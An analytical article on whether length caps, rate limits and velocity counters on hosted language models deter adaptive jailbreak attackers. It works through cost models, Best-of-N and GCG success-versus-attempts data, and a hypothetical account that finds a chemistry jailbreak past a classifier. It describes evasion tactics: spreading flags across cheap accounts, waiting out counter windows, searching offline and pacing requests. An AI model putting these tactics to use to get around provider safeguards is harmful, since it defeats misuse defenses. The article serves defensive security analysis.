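# Length caps, rate limits and velocity counters as defenses against adaptive attackers on language models

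## Length caps, rate limits, velocity counters and what an attack costs

Length caps, rate limits and velocity counters are ways for a provider to restrict how customers use its language model. A length cap limits how much text a customer can send or receive at once. A rate limit restricts the number of requests an account can make in a given period. A velocity counter tallies an account's suspicious requests, and the provider slows or suspends the account when the tally gets too high. All three cost little to run. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives preventing misuse and managing capacity as reasons for its limits in its *Rate limits* documentation.

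It is less clear how such limits affect someone determined to misuse a model. They might make an attack so expensive that few people try it, but they might also push the attacker to a second account, a different technique or another company's model, leaving the total harm about the same.

### How a provider protects a hosted model

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run their strongest models on servers they control, and customers reach those models through a chat page or a programming interface (API). Every request passes through those servers, so the provider can enforce limits such as rate limits, which it can't enforce on a model that users have downloaded.

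Developers train hosted models to refuse harmful requests and run safety classifiers, which are separate models that screen inputs and outputs for forbidden content. They also set account rules, which include terms of use, warnings, suspensions and, for some services, identity checks. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey), by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), sorts the technical defenses by the stage at which they act: screening the input, adding standing safety instructions, retraining the model, intervening while it is writing, and filtering the output. It has no separate category for limits on length and pace.

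A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its provider has trained or configured it to refuse. Xu and colleagues describe it as a transformation in which the attacker rewrites a request the model would refuse, and succeeds if the answer fulfills the purpose of the original request. A universal jailbreak is one reusable technique that works on most harmful requests in a field, such as chemistry. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer within a stated number of attempts. The number of attempts matters here because rate limits and velocity counters restrict it.

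An adaptive attacker knows or learns what the defense is and changes method in response. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) contrasts this with a prompt from a fixed set, which stays the same however the defense responds. An attacker who reads each reply and revises the next attempt can find the defense's weaknesses. Yet according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), researchers commonly test defenses on old collections of jailbreak prompts that worked against some earlier model. A length cap would score well on such a test. A 10,000-token cap, for example, stops every 20,000-token prompt in an old collection, but that is poor evidence that it would stop an attacker who knows about the cap and writes shorter prompts.

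Most attackers on hosted models have black-box access, meaning they can send text and read replies, including refusals, but cannot see inside the model. Xu and colleagues also allow such an attacker a surrogate model to practice on, and the provider's counters don't record that practice.

### How each limit works

A length cap is a maximum on input tokens, output tokens or turns in a conversation. A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes text, usually a word or a piece of one. The server counts the tokens in the incoming text and returns an error if there are too many. It counts output tokens as the model writes them and stops at the maximum. A defensive cap is set below the model's context window, which is the most text the model can take into account at once. The server needs no record of the customer to enforce a cap on tokens. For a cap on turns, it needs only the current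 conversation, so a customer can reset the count by opening a new one.

A rate limit is a maximum number of requests or tokens per account, key or address in a period. One common way to enforce it is a token bucket, where "token" confusingly means a permit and has nothing to do with text. Each account has an imaginary bucket that holds at most B permits and refills at r permits per second. If the bucket held b permits after the last request, and t seconds have passed, it now holds

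min(B, b + r × t)

permits. A request that needs c permits goes through if the bucket holds at least c, and the server then subtracts c. B therefore sets the largest possible burst and r sets the long-run pace. A sliding window works from a log instead: the server counts the account's requests over the past W seconds and refuses the next one if the count has reached N. Cruder systems reset the count at fixed times, which lets a customer send one full quota just before the reset and another just after it.

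Anthropic uses a token bucket to enforce separate limits on each organization's requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute. A nominal 60 requests a minute may in practice mean one per second. A "ramp limit" also restricts how fast an organization's usage can grow: each minute it can go one step above its recent peak. These limits are generous because legitimate businesses send a lot of requests. The lowest standard set for Claude Fable 5.2 allows 4,000 requests a minute, or 5.76 million a day if a customer could keep it up. Someone rewriting prompts by hand would never reach that limit. New organizations may start with lower limits, and customers are likely to reach a monthly spending cap ($500 on the Start tier) sooner. How far a limit can be tightened depends on its headroom, the ratio between the use it must stop and the use ordinary customers need.

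A velocity counter counts chosen events per account or other identifier within a time window and triggers an action when the count reaches a threshold. PayPal's *Risk Threshold Rules*, a guide for merchants who take card payments, lists the settings for such a rule: the operation to count, the field that identifies the customer, the threshold, the window and the action. In PayPal's example, the system rejects the seventh and every later card verification attempt with the same email address within 15 minutes. PayPal suggests that merchants begin with a rule that only sends them an email, and switch to rejection once they have seen that the rule catches the right people.

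For a language model, the event to count is usually a request that a safety classifier or the model itself flags as suspicious. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes how the company sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. An organization that repeatedly reaches high risk levels gets an error and a warning email, and if the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off its access to the model. Before taking that step, OpenAI may hold back a user's answer while it runs further checks. Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring* describes similar scoring that considers how often harmful content appears and how severe it is.

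A counter that relies on a classifier is only partly a structural control, meaning a limit that ignores what a request means, because the classifier has to read each request to decide whether to count it. When the classifier is wrong, so is the count. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that the company's safeguards may sometimes flag legitimate security research, and that customers who think they have lost access by mistake can appeal.

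The counter also has to track individual users, but a business that builds an app on a model may have thousands of users behind one account. OpenAI asks such businesses to attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a stable code for the individual user. According to OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, this lowers the risk that one person's misuse disrupts everyone else's access. OpenAI also tells these businesses to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, which would give them a new code and a count of zero.

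### One account over one day

Suppose a hypothetical provider caps inputs at 8,000 tokens, gives each account a bucket of 20 requests that refills at one request every six seconds, and suspends an account on its fifth flagged request in 24 hours. An account holder who wants prohibited help with chemistry starts with a dozen ordinary homework questions, which trigger none of these limits.

At ten, the account holder submits a 30,000-token text with the harmful request near the end. The server rejects it for length before the classifier runs, so the count of flagged requests stays at zero.

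At eleven, a script sends shorter variations, one per second for a minute. The bucket starts with 20 permits and gains 10 during the minute, so about 30 requests get through and about 30 fail. The classifier flags three of the requests that get through.

After lunch the account holder stops using the script and writes prompts by hand, sending about one every ten minutes, which is too slow for the rate limit to have any effect. At 2:20 the classifier flags a fourth request. At 2:50 a new wording gets past the classifier and the model answers it, so the count stays at four. At 3:05 the account holder tries the same wording on another question. The classifier flags it, the count reaches five, and the provider suspends the account.

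The suspension came fifteen minutes too late to prevent the first harmful answer. This problem isn't specific to the invented timetable, because a counter of flagged requests counts only failed attempts. A jailbreak that fools the classifier adds nothing to the count, so the counter can help only by stopping the search before it succeeds or by limiting how long the attacker can use a jailbreak once it is found. After four flags, the account holder could also have waited until just after eleven the next morning, when the first three would have dropped out of the 24-hour window, leaving only one on the count.

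### Where velocity checks come from

In telephone fraud, "velocity" once meant physical speed. A velocity check looked for two calls so close in time and so far apart that one person could not have made both. *Combining Data Mining and Machine Learning for Effective User Profiling* (Fawcett and Provost, 1996) tested this check against "cloned" cell phones, which carried a customer's stolen identification numbers and ran up calls on that customer's bill. A fifth of the account-days in the New York test data were fraudulent, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have been right 80% of the time. A detector built on the velocity check and on overlapping calls was right 81% of the time. A plain threshold on daily airtime was right 87% of the time and cut the estimated cost of fraud and false alarms from about $18,100 to about $6,100.

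That result is encouraging for crude counters, but the bandits in the data were making calls at a stranger's expense and had every reason to talk for as long as they could. Their heavy use was close to being the crime itself, whereas someone who needs a single answer from a language model has no such reason to attract attention through heavy use.

Card payments offer a closer parallel, because there the attacker is searching. A thief who has a card number but lacks its three-digit security code can guess, and Visa's *Protect Against Account Testing and Fraudulent Authorizations* (2016) recommends limiting the number of declined attempts. There are 1,000 possible codes, so a limit of five guesses leaves the thief a 0.5% chance on any one card. But the limit applies to each card separately, so a thief with 200 stolen cards can make five guesses on each and expect to get one right. Visa's later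 *Anti-Enumeration and Account Testing Best Practices for Merchants* (2023) recommends that merchants also watch velocity by internet address, device and email, restrict how many accounts one address can create, and insert random pauses to slow guessing.

Websites adopted the same tools against spam and automated abuse. In Coding Horror's *Rate Limiting and Velocity Checking*, Jeff Atwood, a co-founder of the programming site Stack Overflow, called rate limits a site's first line of defense. His own site used puzzles to block automated posting, but a person solved them by hand as fast as possible to post spam. The site responded by limiting new users to one question every ten minutes. Atwood also noted that per-user limits don't stop someone who automates the creation of 100 puppet accounts.

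### What an attack costs

Attacker cost is whatever an attacker has to give up to get the result, whether in money or in something else the attacker values. Researchers long measured it by the number of queries alone. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, objected that queries to a security system do not all cost the same. A harmless query costs almost nothing. A query that the system flags may cost the attacker the account. They proposed a formula with two terms:

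cost = (all queries × base cost) + (flagged queries × cost of a flag)

The base cost includes processing, bandwidth and the effect of throttling on anyone who sends too many queries. Every query incurs it, and flagged queries also incur the second charge. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote about image classifiers, such as nudity filters, but the formula carries over fairly easily to language models.

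A rate limit raises the base cost only for attackers fast enough to hit it. A velocity counter raises the cost of a flag. A length cap affects the formula less directly. It rules out some methods, so attackers who relied on them have to use others, which may take more queries or draw more flags. If a short method works just as well as the long one, the cap adds nothing to either term.

In a hypothetical attack, the attacker sends 2,000 requests at one cent each, and 300 of them are flagged. The provider suspends an account on its tenth flag in seven days, and a new account costs $20 (a later section covers real prices). The attacker uses up 30 accounts, so each flag costs $2 and the whole attack costs $20 + $600 = $620. Making every request ten times as expensive would add $180, while suspending accounts on the fifth flag would add $600. In general, a flag costs roughly the price of a replacement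 account divided by the number of flags an account survives, so flags add little to the cost of an attack when accounts are nearly free.

An attacker can also avoid this cost by keeping each account to nine flags a week, which is below the threshold. Drawing 300 flags would then take one account 34 weeks, or 34 accounts one week. Attackers may also find ways to draw fewer flags, as Debenedetti and colleagues did with image filters by sending a larger number of harmless queries. They concede that the true cost of a query is hard to estimate, and recommend that researchers report both counts so that others can apply their own prices.

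The formula has no term for labor or skill. Rewriting prompts by hand takes hours. Attackers increasingly give this work to a second language model, but Xu and colleagues find that most jailbreaks still rely heavily on human-designed strategies. One person may spend months acquiring a skill and then share it in a single post. The formula includes throttling in the base cost, but how much a delay matters depends on the attacker. A week's wait is a nuisance to a spammer and may not matter to someone planning an attack for next year.

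Then there is the risk of arrest. Schechter and Smith, in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, built it into a model of a thief who uses one software weakness against victim after victim. Let L be the loot from a successful theft, f the chance that an attempt fails, p the chance of conviction, F the punishment in dollars, and d the chance that using the weakness reveals it to the defenders, who then repair it. The weakness is worth

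((1 − f) × L − p × F) / d

to the thief. The top line is the expected profit from one theft, and 1/d is the number of thefts the thief can expect before the repair. With loot of $1,000, a 50% failure rate, a 1% chance of a $10,000 punishment and a 10% chance of exposure, the weakness is worth $4,000. Doubling the chance of exposure to 20% halves that to $2,000, even if the police get no better at catching thieves.

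A universal jailbreak resembles such a weakness because its value lies in repeated use, and each use gives the provider another chance to notice and fix it. If a velocity counter alerts human investigators to flagged accounts, attackers may therefore lose the jailbreak as well as the accounts. But Schechter and Smith's model assumes a thief who wants money and will not attack at an expected loss. They explicitly exclude terrorists from that assumption, and terrorists are among the people a provider worries about most when the subject is chemistry or biology.

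### Work factor and cost to break

Measuring security by the attacker's expense is an old idea. Analysts of physical security compared the cost of getting around a barrier, usually called the work factor, with the resources of a potential attacker. By 1975 computer scientists were asking whether the principle suited their own field. It seemed easy to apply to passwords. There are 26^4 = 456,976 four-letter passwords, and having to type each one at a terminal is tedious and in effect imposes a rate limit. A computer that can test a million a second gets through them all in less than half a second.

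The same computer scientists doubted that the principle would carry over well. Many protections can't be attacked by trying every combination. Attackers get past them indirectly, by waiting for hardware to fail or looking for a mistake in how the system was built, and it is very hard to estimate reliably how long that takes. Most jailbreaks are indirect in this way. Nobody can count the possible prompts and divide by the rate limit to find how long an attack would take, so the number of attempts it needs has to be estimated from experiments, and that number can drop suddenly when someone finds a better method.

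Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed using a market to estimate a system's cost to break, which he defined as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. A company could make this estimate by offering rewards. If someone sells it a working attack on a system for $5,000, the cost to break that system is at most $5,000. If the company offers $5,000 for every flaw in its own product, repairs each one reported, and the reports stop, the cost is probably at least $5,000.

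Because this definition uses the lowest cost to anyone, a length cap that makes one family of jailbreaks ten times as expensive does not raise the cost to break if a different family was already the cheapest. Schechter warns in a footnote that a system that costs $1,000 to break might seem safe enough for protecting $100, but only if the attacker cannot spread the expense over ten or more thefts. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak can spread it over every question in the field and every person who receives a copy.

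### What a higher cost can lead to

When a limit makes an attack take more money, time or effort, the attacker may give up, either because the answer is no longer worth it or because they have run out of money, time or patience. Another attacker may continue more slowly and get the answer later. This delay is useful if the provider fixes the weakness in the meantime. Additional attempts also leave more traces, so someone at the provider may detect the attack. A blocked attacker may also switch to another method, time, account, target or kind of abuse, which is known as displacement.

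Most of this happened to the invented account in a single day. The account holder never gave up, but the length cap pushed them to shorter prompts, the bucket slowed their script, and the counter led to detection, though only after the model had given a harmful answer.

Schechter and Smith say an organization should aim to make attacks on it unprofitable and to be the last target a thief would choose. A provider that achieves only the second goal displaces attackers to other providers. It has fewer attackers to deal with, but the public gains much less, because instructions for making a poison are equally dangerous from any company's model.

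The provider cannot easily tell these outcomes apart from its records. An account that stops sending requests after a warning may belong to someone who has given up, is waiting for the window to pass, or has moved to a competitor. A fall in flagged requests is consistent with all three, and also with an attacker who has learned to write prompts that the classifier does not flag.

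## Three views of what cheap limits achieve

Some security writers expect a cheap limit to make many attacks too expensive to be worthwhile. Others expect attackers to learn the rule and work around it. A third group thinks such a limit stops very few attackers by itself but slows them enough for the provider to catch them. All three views can be true, since the same limit may discourage a prankster and only redirect a professional. But they give a provider different reasons to adopt a limit and different ways to judge whether it works.

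### Small costs deter many attackers

Most internet users ignore most security advice, yet most of them get through a given year unharmed. Florêncio and Herley (2011) argue in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* that this is because someone who attacks people en masse faces the combined effort of all of them and needs the attack to be profitable on average. Under the usual "weakest-link" analysis, in which an attacker gets in through whichever defense is poorest, careless users should be in constant trouble.

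Their example is a bank customer whose password is the name of the family dog. Learning the name would open that account, but learning a million dogs' names would cost far more than it brought in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each name costs $1 to research and one account in 5,000 yields $1,000. A thief who researches a million customers spends $1 million and collects $200,000, for a loss of $800,000.

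Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, states the condition formally. Let G be the gain from an attack and C its cost. A criminal who wants money will attack only if the average gain, with failures included in the average, exceeds the cost:

E{G} − C > 0

An attacker has to find suitable victims and turn access into cash, and both add to the cost of an attack. Thieves who steal bank passwords need "money mules" to accept a transfer and send the money on in a form the bank can't reverse, and each mule can be used for only one or two transfers. The gains can be tiny. Herley reports that control of a thousand infected computers apparently sold for about $100 to $180, or 10 to 18 cents each. He concludes that cost is the main thing limiting attackers, and argues that if attacks were free, spam would overwhelm all other internet traffic.

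Herley calls an attack scalable if reaching twice as many people costs much less than twice as much. A charge on each attempt removes that advantage. For example, a spammer who spends $1,000 on setup, sends a million messages at no further cost, and earns an average of half a cent per message makes a $4,000 profit. A charge of one cent per message would raise the total cost to $11,000 and turn that profit into a $6,000 loss. Proposals to charge a tiny postage on email relied on the same reasoning.

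Proponents of cheap limits on language models argue that attackers weigh cost against gain, and that most attacks are mass attacks with thin margins. They conclude that a limit on length or pace makes many attacks not worth the trouble by adding a little to the cost of each attempt.

Official guidance partly supports the use of such limits. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalog of attacks on AI systems and defenses against them, lists query limits among the defenses. An older copy of the entry, in CIRCL's *MITRE ATLAS Course of Action*, is a single sentence telling providers to limit the number and rate of a user's queries. In the July 2026 version, MITRE adds that such limits can raise the time and cost of refining an attack. It also cautions that attackers may spread requests over several accounts or use stolen credentials, and that a limit may not help against attacks that need few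 requests or are prepared on an offline model.

OpenAI advises businesses that build on its models to limit the length of both inputs and outputs. It says shorter inputs help prevent prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in the text a model reads so that the model follows them instead of its user's. It also says shorter outputs reduce the chance of misuse, but it gives no figures for either effect.

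Some recommendations of limits address attacks other than jailbreaks. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* (2025), from a nonprofit that publishes security advice for software developers, recommends maximum input sizes, rate limits and quotas against attackers who want to crash a service, run up its owner's bill or copy a model by collecting its answers. Those attacks all require heavy use, so a limit on use is an obvious remedy for them, but a jailbreak may require very little use.

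The weakest premise is the one about thin margins. Herley restricts his argument to criminals who want money, and observes that other attackers have often achieved their goal once they gain access. Someone who would pay $50,000 for one answer about a poison will not be put off by an extra $10. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that attackers who must spend effort on each victim concentrate on the few who have far more to take than average. Likewise, a limit that makes every jailbreak more laborious would leave the attackers who most want an answer, so it could stop 99 attackers out of 100 and miss the one who would do the most harm.

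Even for ordinary fraud, a limit on the model may raise a fraudster's total costs very little. If model access makes up 2% of those costs, doubling its price raises the total by 2%. That increase will hardly affect a gang already held back by a shortage of money mules.

Unlike someone attacking a hosted model, a mass attacker on the internet also has to find the right victims, which takes much of the effort. In one of Herley's examples, one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed, so the attacker has to find a visible trait that is 500 times as common among worthwhile victims as among everyone else. Everyone knows where a hosted model is, and a prompt that jailbreaks it from one account will probably work from the next. The weakest-link analysis that Florêncio and Herley reject for the internet as a whole therefore fits a hosted model rather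 well.

### Attackers learn the rule and go around it

By convention in computer security, defenders should assume the attacker knows how the system works. Attackers can easily learn length caps and rate limits, because providers publish their rate limits so that customers can plan around them, and anyone can find a length cap by sending longer and longer texts until one fails.

People who expect displacement think an attacker who knows the rule will look for another method, account or model, and will usually find one that works with about the same effort. If so, the limit stops only people who don't adapt. A provider that wants to know how much the limit helps should test it against someone who is trying to get around it.

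The best-known evidence for this standard of testing is *The Attacker Moves Second*, which Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in October 2025. They adapted attacks to each of 12 published defenses, most with reported attack success rates near zero. One method used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write better attacks. Another had a language model repeatedly alter the most promising prompts. A third used the target model's internal gradients, which outsiders can't see on a hosted model. The team also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defenses by hand.

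| Type of defense | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds instructions or markings to the model's input | Spotlighting over 95%, Prompt Sandwiching over 95%, RPO 98% |
| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers 100%, StruQ 100%, MetaSecAlign 96% |
| Filtering | Screens text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor over 90%, PIGuard 71% |
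| Secret knowledge | Runs a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | Data Sentinel 100%, MELON 95% |

The defenses had looked much stronger against a fixed set of old attacks, which succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. The search method beat MELON 76% of the time when the attacker had no information about how MELON worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew MELON's design.

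On a selected set of tasks and defenses, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors collectively succeeded on every one. A task counted as broken if anyone in the competition broke it. The 100% therefore shows that a large, motivated crowd will find a way through, which is relevant if its members share what they find, but not how often one person with one account would succeed.

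None of the 12 defenses the researchers tested was a structural control such as a length cap, a rate limit or a velocity counter. Only RPO and Circuit Breakers were mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, and the other ten were tested against prompt injection. The paper gives strong reason to distrust any defense tested only against old attacks, but it does not measure what happens when a provider limits length or pace.

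It also leaves out how hard a defense is to break, which matters most for a cheap limit. The researchers assume an attacker with ample computing power and explain that they want to know only whether a defense can be broken. In their view, a defense that fails against a cluster of computers running for 24 hours is not truly secure in the cryptographic sense. That is a reasonable standard for a new safety classifier, but a provider that adds a rate limit usually has a more modest aim, such as making an attack take a week instead of an afternoon. Carlini and Florian Tramèr, another member of the team, had earlier helped devise the formula that weighs queries and flags separately, so they clearly know that an attacker's effort matters.

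A limit on attempts might have made these attacks much harder. Each automated method repeatedly proposes prompts, observes the results and uses them to propose better ones, and every round takes more queries. When the researchers attacked the filters, they gave their search method the detector's verdict and its confidence score, which a provider could withhold. GCG, an older automated method, takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to produce a 20-token string that an attacker adds to a harmful request. At one query every six seconds, that would take almost 18 days.

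Yet an attacker can also use GCG to escape the limit. It uses gradients, so the attacker runs it on a downloaded model, where no provider counts requests. According to an essay in ICLR Blogposts, a collection linked to a machine learning conference, the resulting strings transfer surprisingly well from one model to another. If a string transfers, the hosted provider sees only a short request, not the search that produced it.

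The same essay compares patching individual jailbreaks to whack-a-mole, because a small change to the attack often gets past the patch and the underlying weakness remains. A length cap that blocks one long jailbreak is open to the same objection. The essay also says that deployed systems have become more robust in practice, although every system has been broken in some way. It attributes the improvement mostly to closed systems with many parts that outsiders can't inspect. A limit might be useful as one of those parts even if it would fail alone. *The Attacker Moves Second* similarly allows that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

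Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, offer a more precise way to describe what a limit does. They study distillation, in which someone trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. They describe an attacker by how many queries the attacker can make, how many different prompts are available, and how the provider lets customers interact with the model. A rate limit reduces the number of queries by an amount that depends on how well the attacker can get around it. They argue that a defense can be judged only against a particular attacker. One defense they examined makes a model's answers less useful for training, but an attacker could weaken it without extra queries by deleting repetitive passages from the answers.

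By this standard, "the rate limit prevents jailbreaks" is too vague to test, but researchers can test the claim that "an attacker with one account and no practice model will fail to find a jailbreak within 500 requests." Libon and colleagues add that an overstated defense can be worse than none, because companies and regulators may rely on it and neglect something better.

The weakest premise of the displacement argument is that the attacker's alternative is about as easy and effective. Researchers have shown many times that attackers can get around defenses, but this doesn't mean they can do so without extra effort or worse results. If the new method takes three times as many attempts, or the new provider's model gives worse answers, the limit has hindered the attacker even though the attack continues. A defense can fail the test in *The Attacker Moves Second* and still lengthen an attack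 from ten minutes to ten days.

### Slower attacks give the provider time to respond

OWASP's *Input threats*, a guide to attacks carried out by using a model, says that rate limits slow attacks rather than prevent them outright. They are meant to slow experimentation enough that the provider has a chance to detect it and respond. OWASP wants providers to log every breach of a limit and, where appropriate, investigate it.

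This argument holds only if the attacker needs several attempts to succeed, some of those attempts look suspicious, and the provider connects them to one another and acts before the attacker gets what they want. The limit slows the attacker's search so that the provider has time to connect the attempts and act.

The timing is easy to calculate. If an attack needs N requests, and the attacker has k accounts that can each send r requests per minute, it takes

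N / (k × r)

minutes. OWASP gives the example of an attack that needs 10,000 interactions at one per minute, which takes about 167 hours, or roughly seven days. With ten accounts it takes less than 17 hours. At Anthropic's 4,000 requests a minute for Claude Fable 5.2, one account could finish in two and a half minutes.

Slowing an attack does little good unless someone responds within the time gained. OpenAI usually cuts off an organization after seven days (168 hours), and an attacker on OWASP's schedule would finish an hour before that. OpenAI can act sooner against an individual user, by blocking that user's safety identifier, when it is confident that the user has broken the rules.

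Many attacks also need far fewer than 10,000 requests. OWASP estimates that prompt injection may take dozens to hundreds of tailored inputs, and notes that attackers can often skip the trial and error by using prompts already known to work. At a limit of one request per minute, an attacker can make a hundred attempts in less than two hours. Rate limits don't affect attacks that succeed on the first try, as OWASP acknowledges.

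Extra time is most useful when staff have to read the conversations, look for related accounts, or retrain the classifier. It makes less difference to an automatic velocity counter. If a provider suspends accounts on the fifth flagged request within a set window, it doesn't matter whether the fifth flag arrives after a minute or after several hours in that window. The counter limits how many mistakes an attacker can make with one account, while a rate limit gives staff longer to work out what the attacker is doing.

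A strict rate limit could also make attacks harder to detect, because it gives attackers a reason to slow down. Herley notes that mass attacks are very visible because it is hard to reach millions of people unnoticed, and a script that sends thousands of prompts in an hour is easy to spot too. An attacker who knows the limit might instead send 100 prompts a day from each of several accounts, and each account will look like an ordinary customer's.

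OWASP suggests capping total use across all customers, so that an attacker gains nothing by spreading requests over several accounts. That could work for a small internal tool, but on a service with millions of customers, a total cap tight enough to hinder one attacker would shut out nearly everyone else. OWASP's more promising suggestion is to look for patterns across a series of inputs, such as many small variations on one request, and to link accounts that seem to belong together. OWASP says this works only if the provider can reliably group inputs by person or source. It also recommends making accounts harder to open, for example by checking identity.

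That ability to group requests is the weakest part of the argument. A provider may log every suspicious request and still fail to see that thirty accounts belong to one person. The logs are also least informative about the best attackers, who draw few flags. OWASP warns that quick automatic responses can disrupt legitimate customers when the detector is wrong.

If this account of limits is right, a rate limit is nearly useless unless someone watches the logs, however many requests it blocks. A provider should track how long it takes to respond after an attacker's first suspicious request, and compare that with how long the attacker needs to succeed.

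### Five questions that divide the views

The disagreement turns on facts that experiments and market prices can help to settle.

1. How quickly does an attacker's chance of success grow with the number of attempts? If each attempt has an independent 1% chance, an attacker who gets 100 attempts succeeds about 63% of the time, and one who gets 10 succeeds less than 10% of the time. A limit on attempts would then be valuable. If the attempts are all versions of one trick, a defense that stops the first will probably stop the rest, and the limit adds little. Attackers who use a language model to invent many different tricks are closer to the independent case. Experiments with Best-of-N, a method that resubmits random variations of a request, measure this growth directly.

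2. Do successful attacks need long inputs or long conversations? The 20-token strings that GCG produces are a sign that at least some attacks need very little room.

3. Do flagged requests reveal a search before it succeeds? An attacker who typically draws 50 flags on the way to a working jailbreak gives the provider plenty of warning. One who draws two will look much like a customer whom the classifier has misjudged, and a threshold low enough to stop the attacker would also suspend the customer.

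4. How much does a replacement account cost? Besides making flags cheap, cheap accounts multiply the attacker's speed and help to hide the connection between requests, so a low price weakens the case for deterrence and the case for detection together.

5. Does a displaced attacker end up worse off? Jailbreaks do not cost the same at every provider, and some models give much better answers than others. If the attacker has to pay more or settle for a weaker model, displacement is itself a cost, and much of the quarrel over whether limits deter or merely redirect disappears. If an equally capable model will answer for nothing, the limit has protected the provider's reputation and nobody else.

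## How far a limit on attempts lowers the attacker's success

A language model usually picks each token at random from a weighted list of candidates, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one attempt and an answer on the next. Small changes to the prompt add more variation. An attacker who is refused can therefore try again, and how much a limit on attempts helps depends on how quickly the chance of success rises with the number of attempts.

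### One request

Suppose that each attempt at a particular harmful request succeeds with probability p, whatever happened on earlier attempts. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, an attacker limited to N attempts has a 1 − (1 − p)^N chance of succeeding at least once. When N is much smaller than 1/p, this chance is close to N × p, so cutting the cap to a tenth cuts the chance to about a tenth. When N is several times larger than 1/p, the attacker is almost certain to succeed and the cap makes almost no difference. For example, if p is 0.1% for a given request, lowering the cap from 10,000 attempts to 1,000 reduces the attacker's chance of success from nearly 100% to 63%, and lowering it to 100 reduces the chance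 to 9.5%.

If p is zero, perhaps because a classifier catches every version of the request, extra attempts are useless. If the attacker learns from each refusal, p rises from one attempt to the next, and the formula underestimates the attacker's chances.

### Many requests

Some harmful requests are much easier to get answered than others. Imagine a test set with five equal groups of requests, each ten times as hard as the one before:

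| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Average | 15% | 35% | 55% | 75% |

Within each group, success rises steeply over a fairly narrow range of attempts, but the average across groups rises by only about 20 percentage points for every tenfold increase in attempts. The attacker succeeds on the easy requests almost immediately, and most of the later attempts go to requests that rarely succeed. A cap of 100 attempts therefore reduces success by only about half here, compared with nine-tenths for the single request.

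*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) shows when such a mixture produces a power law, in which multiplying the attempts by ten always divides the failure rate by the same number. After N attempts, the attacker has almost certainly broken the requests whose p is well above 1/N and probably not those whose p is well below it, so the share still unbroken is roughly the share with p below 1/N. If the share of requests with p below some small number x is proportional to x^b, the failure rate is proportional to N^(−b). With b = 0.3, making ten times as many attempts only halves the failure rate.

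Schaeffer and colleagues checked this against jailbreak data. The attacker's failure rate on each request fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the simple formula predicts, while the average over all requests followed a power law. The exception was Llama 3 8B, a small open model. Every request in the test set eventually got through on that model, so there were no nearly impossible requests to slow the fall in the average.

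### Best-of-N jailbreaking

Much of that data came from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024). Their method randomly changes a request's spelling and capitalization and resubmits it until the model gives a harmful answer or the attempts run out. They tested 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection for comparing jailbreaks, with up to 10,000 variations of each. GPT-4o graded the replies, and the researchers read every reply it marked as harmful. They counted an answer as a success if it contained relevant information, even if incomplete.

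When the researchers sent each request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet once and unaltered, the success rate was 0.6%, compared with 78% when they tried 10,000 variations. The models date from 2024, and the results are now mainly of historical interest.

| Model | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts | Share of success removed by a cap of 100 instead of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% | 29% |
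| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 85% | 95% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% | 44% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% | 47% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 42% | 64% | 71% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% | 78% |

Making the cap a hundred times tighter removes slightly less than half of the attacker's success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and more than three-quarters on Gemini 1.5 Pro (tested with Google's optional safety filter off). The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, shows that the tighter cap reduces success more on models that are harder to break, because an attacker needs the later attempts to break them. On Claude 3 Opus, the attacker has usually succeeded before reaching the cap.

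Hughes and colleagues fitted the results with the curve

−log(success) = a × N^(−b)

where log is the natural logarithm. When success is high, −log(success) is close to the failure rate. The two end points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41.19% at 100 attempts and 77.99% at 10,000, imply that b is about 0.28 and a about 3.2. That curve predicts 56.6% at 500 attempts, and the figure in the paper's cost appendix is 56.60%. Elsewhere the paper gives 68% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 500 attempts and 56% for GPT-4o, but the appendix has 66% for GPT-4o, so the two labels were probably swapped.

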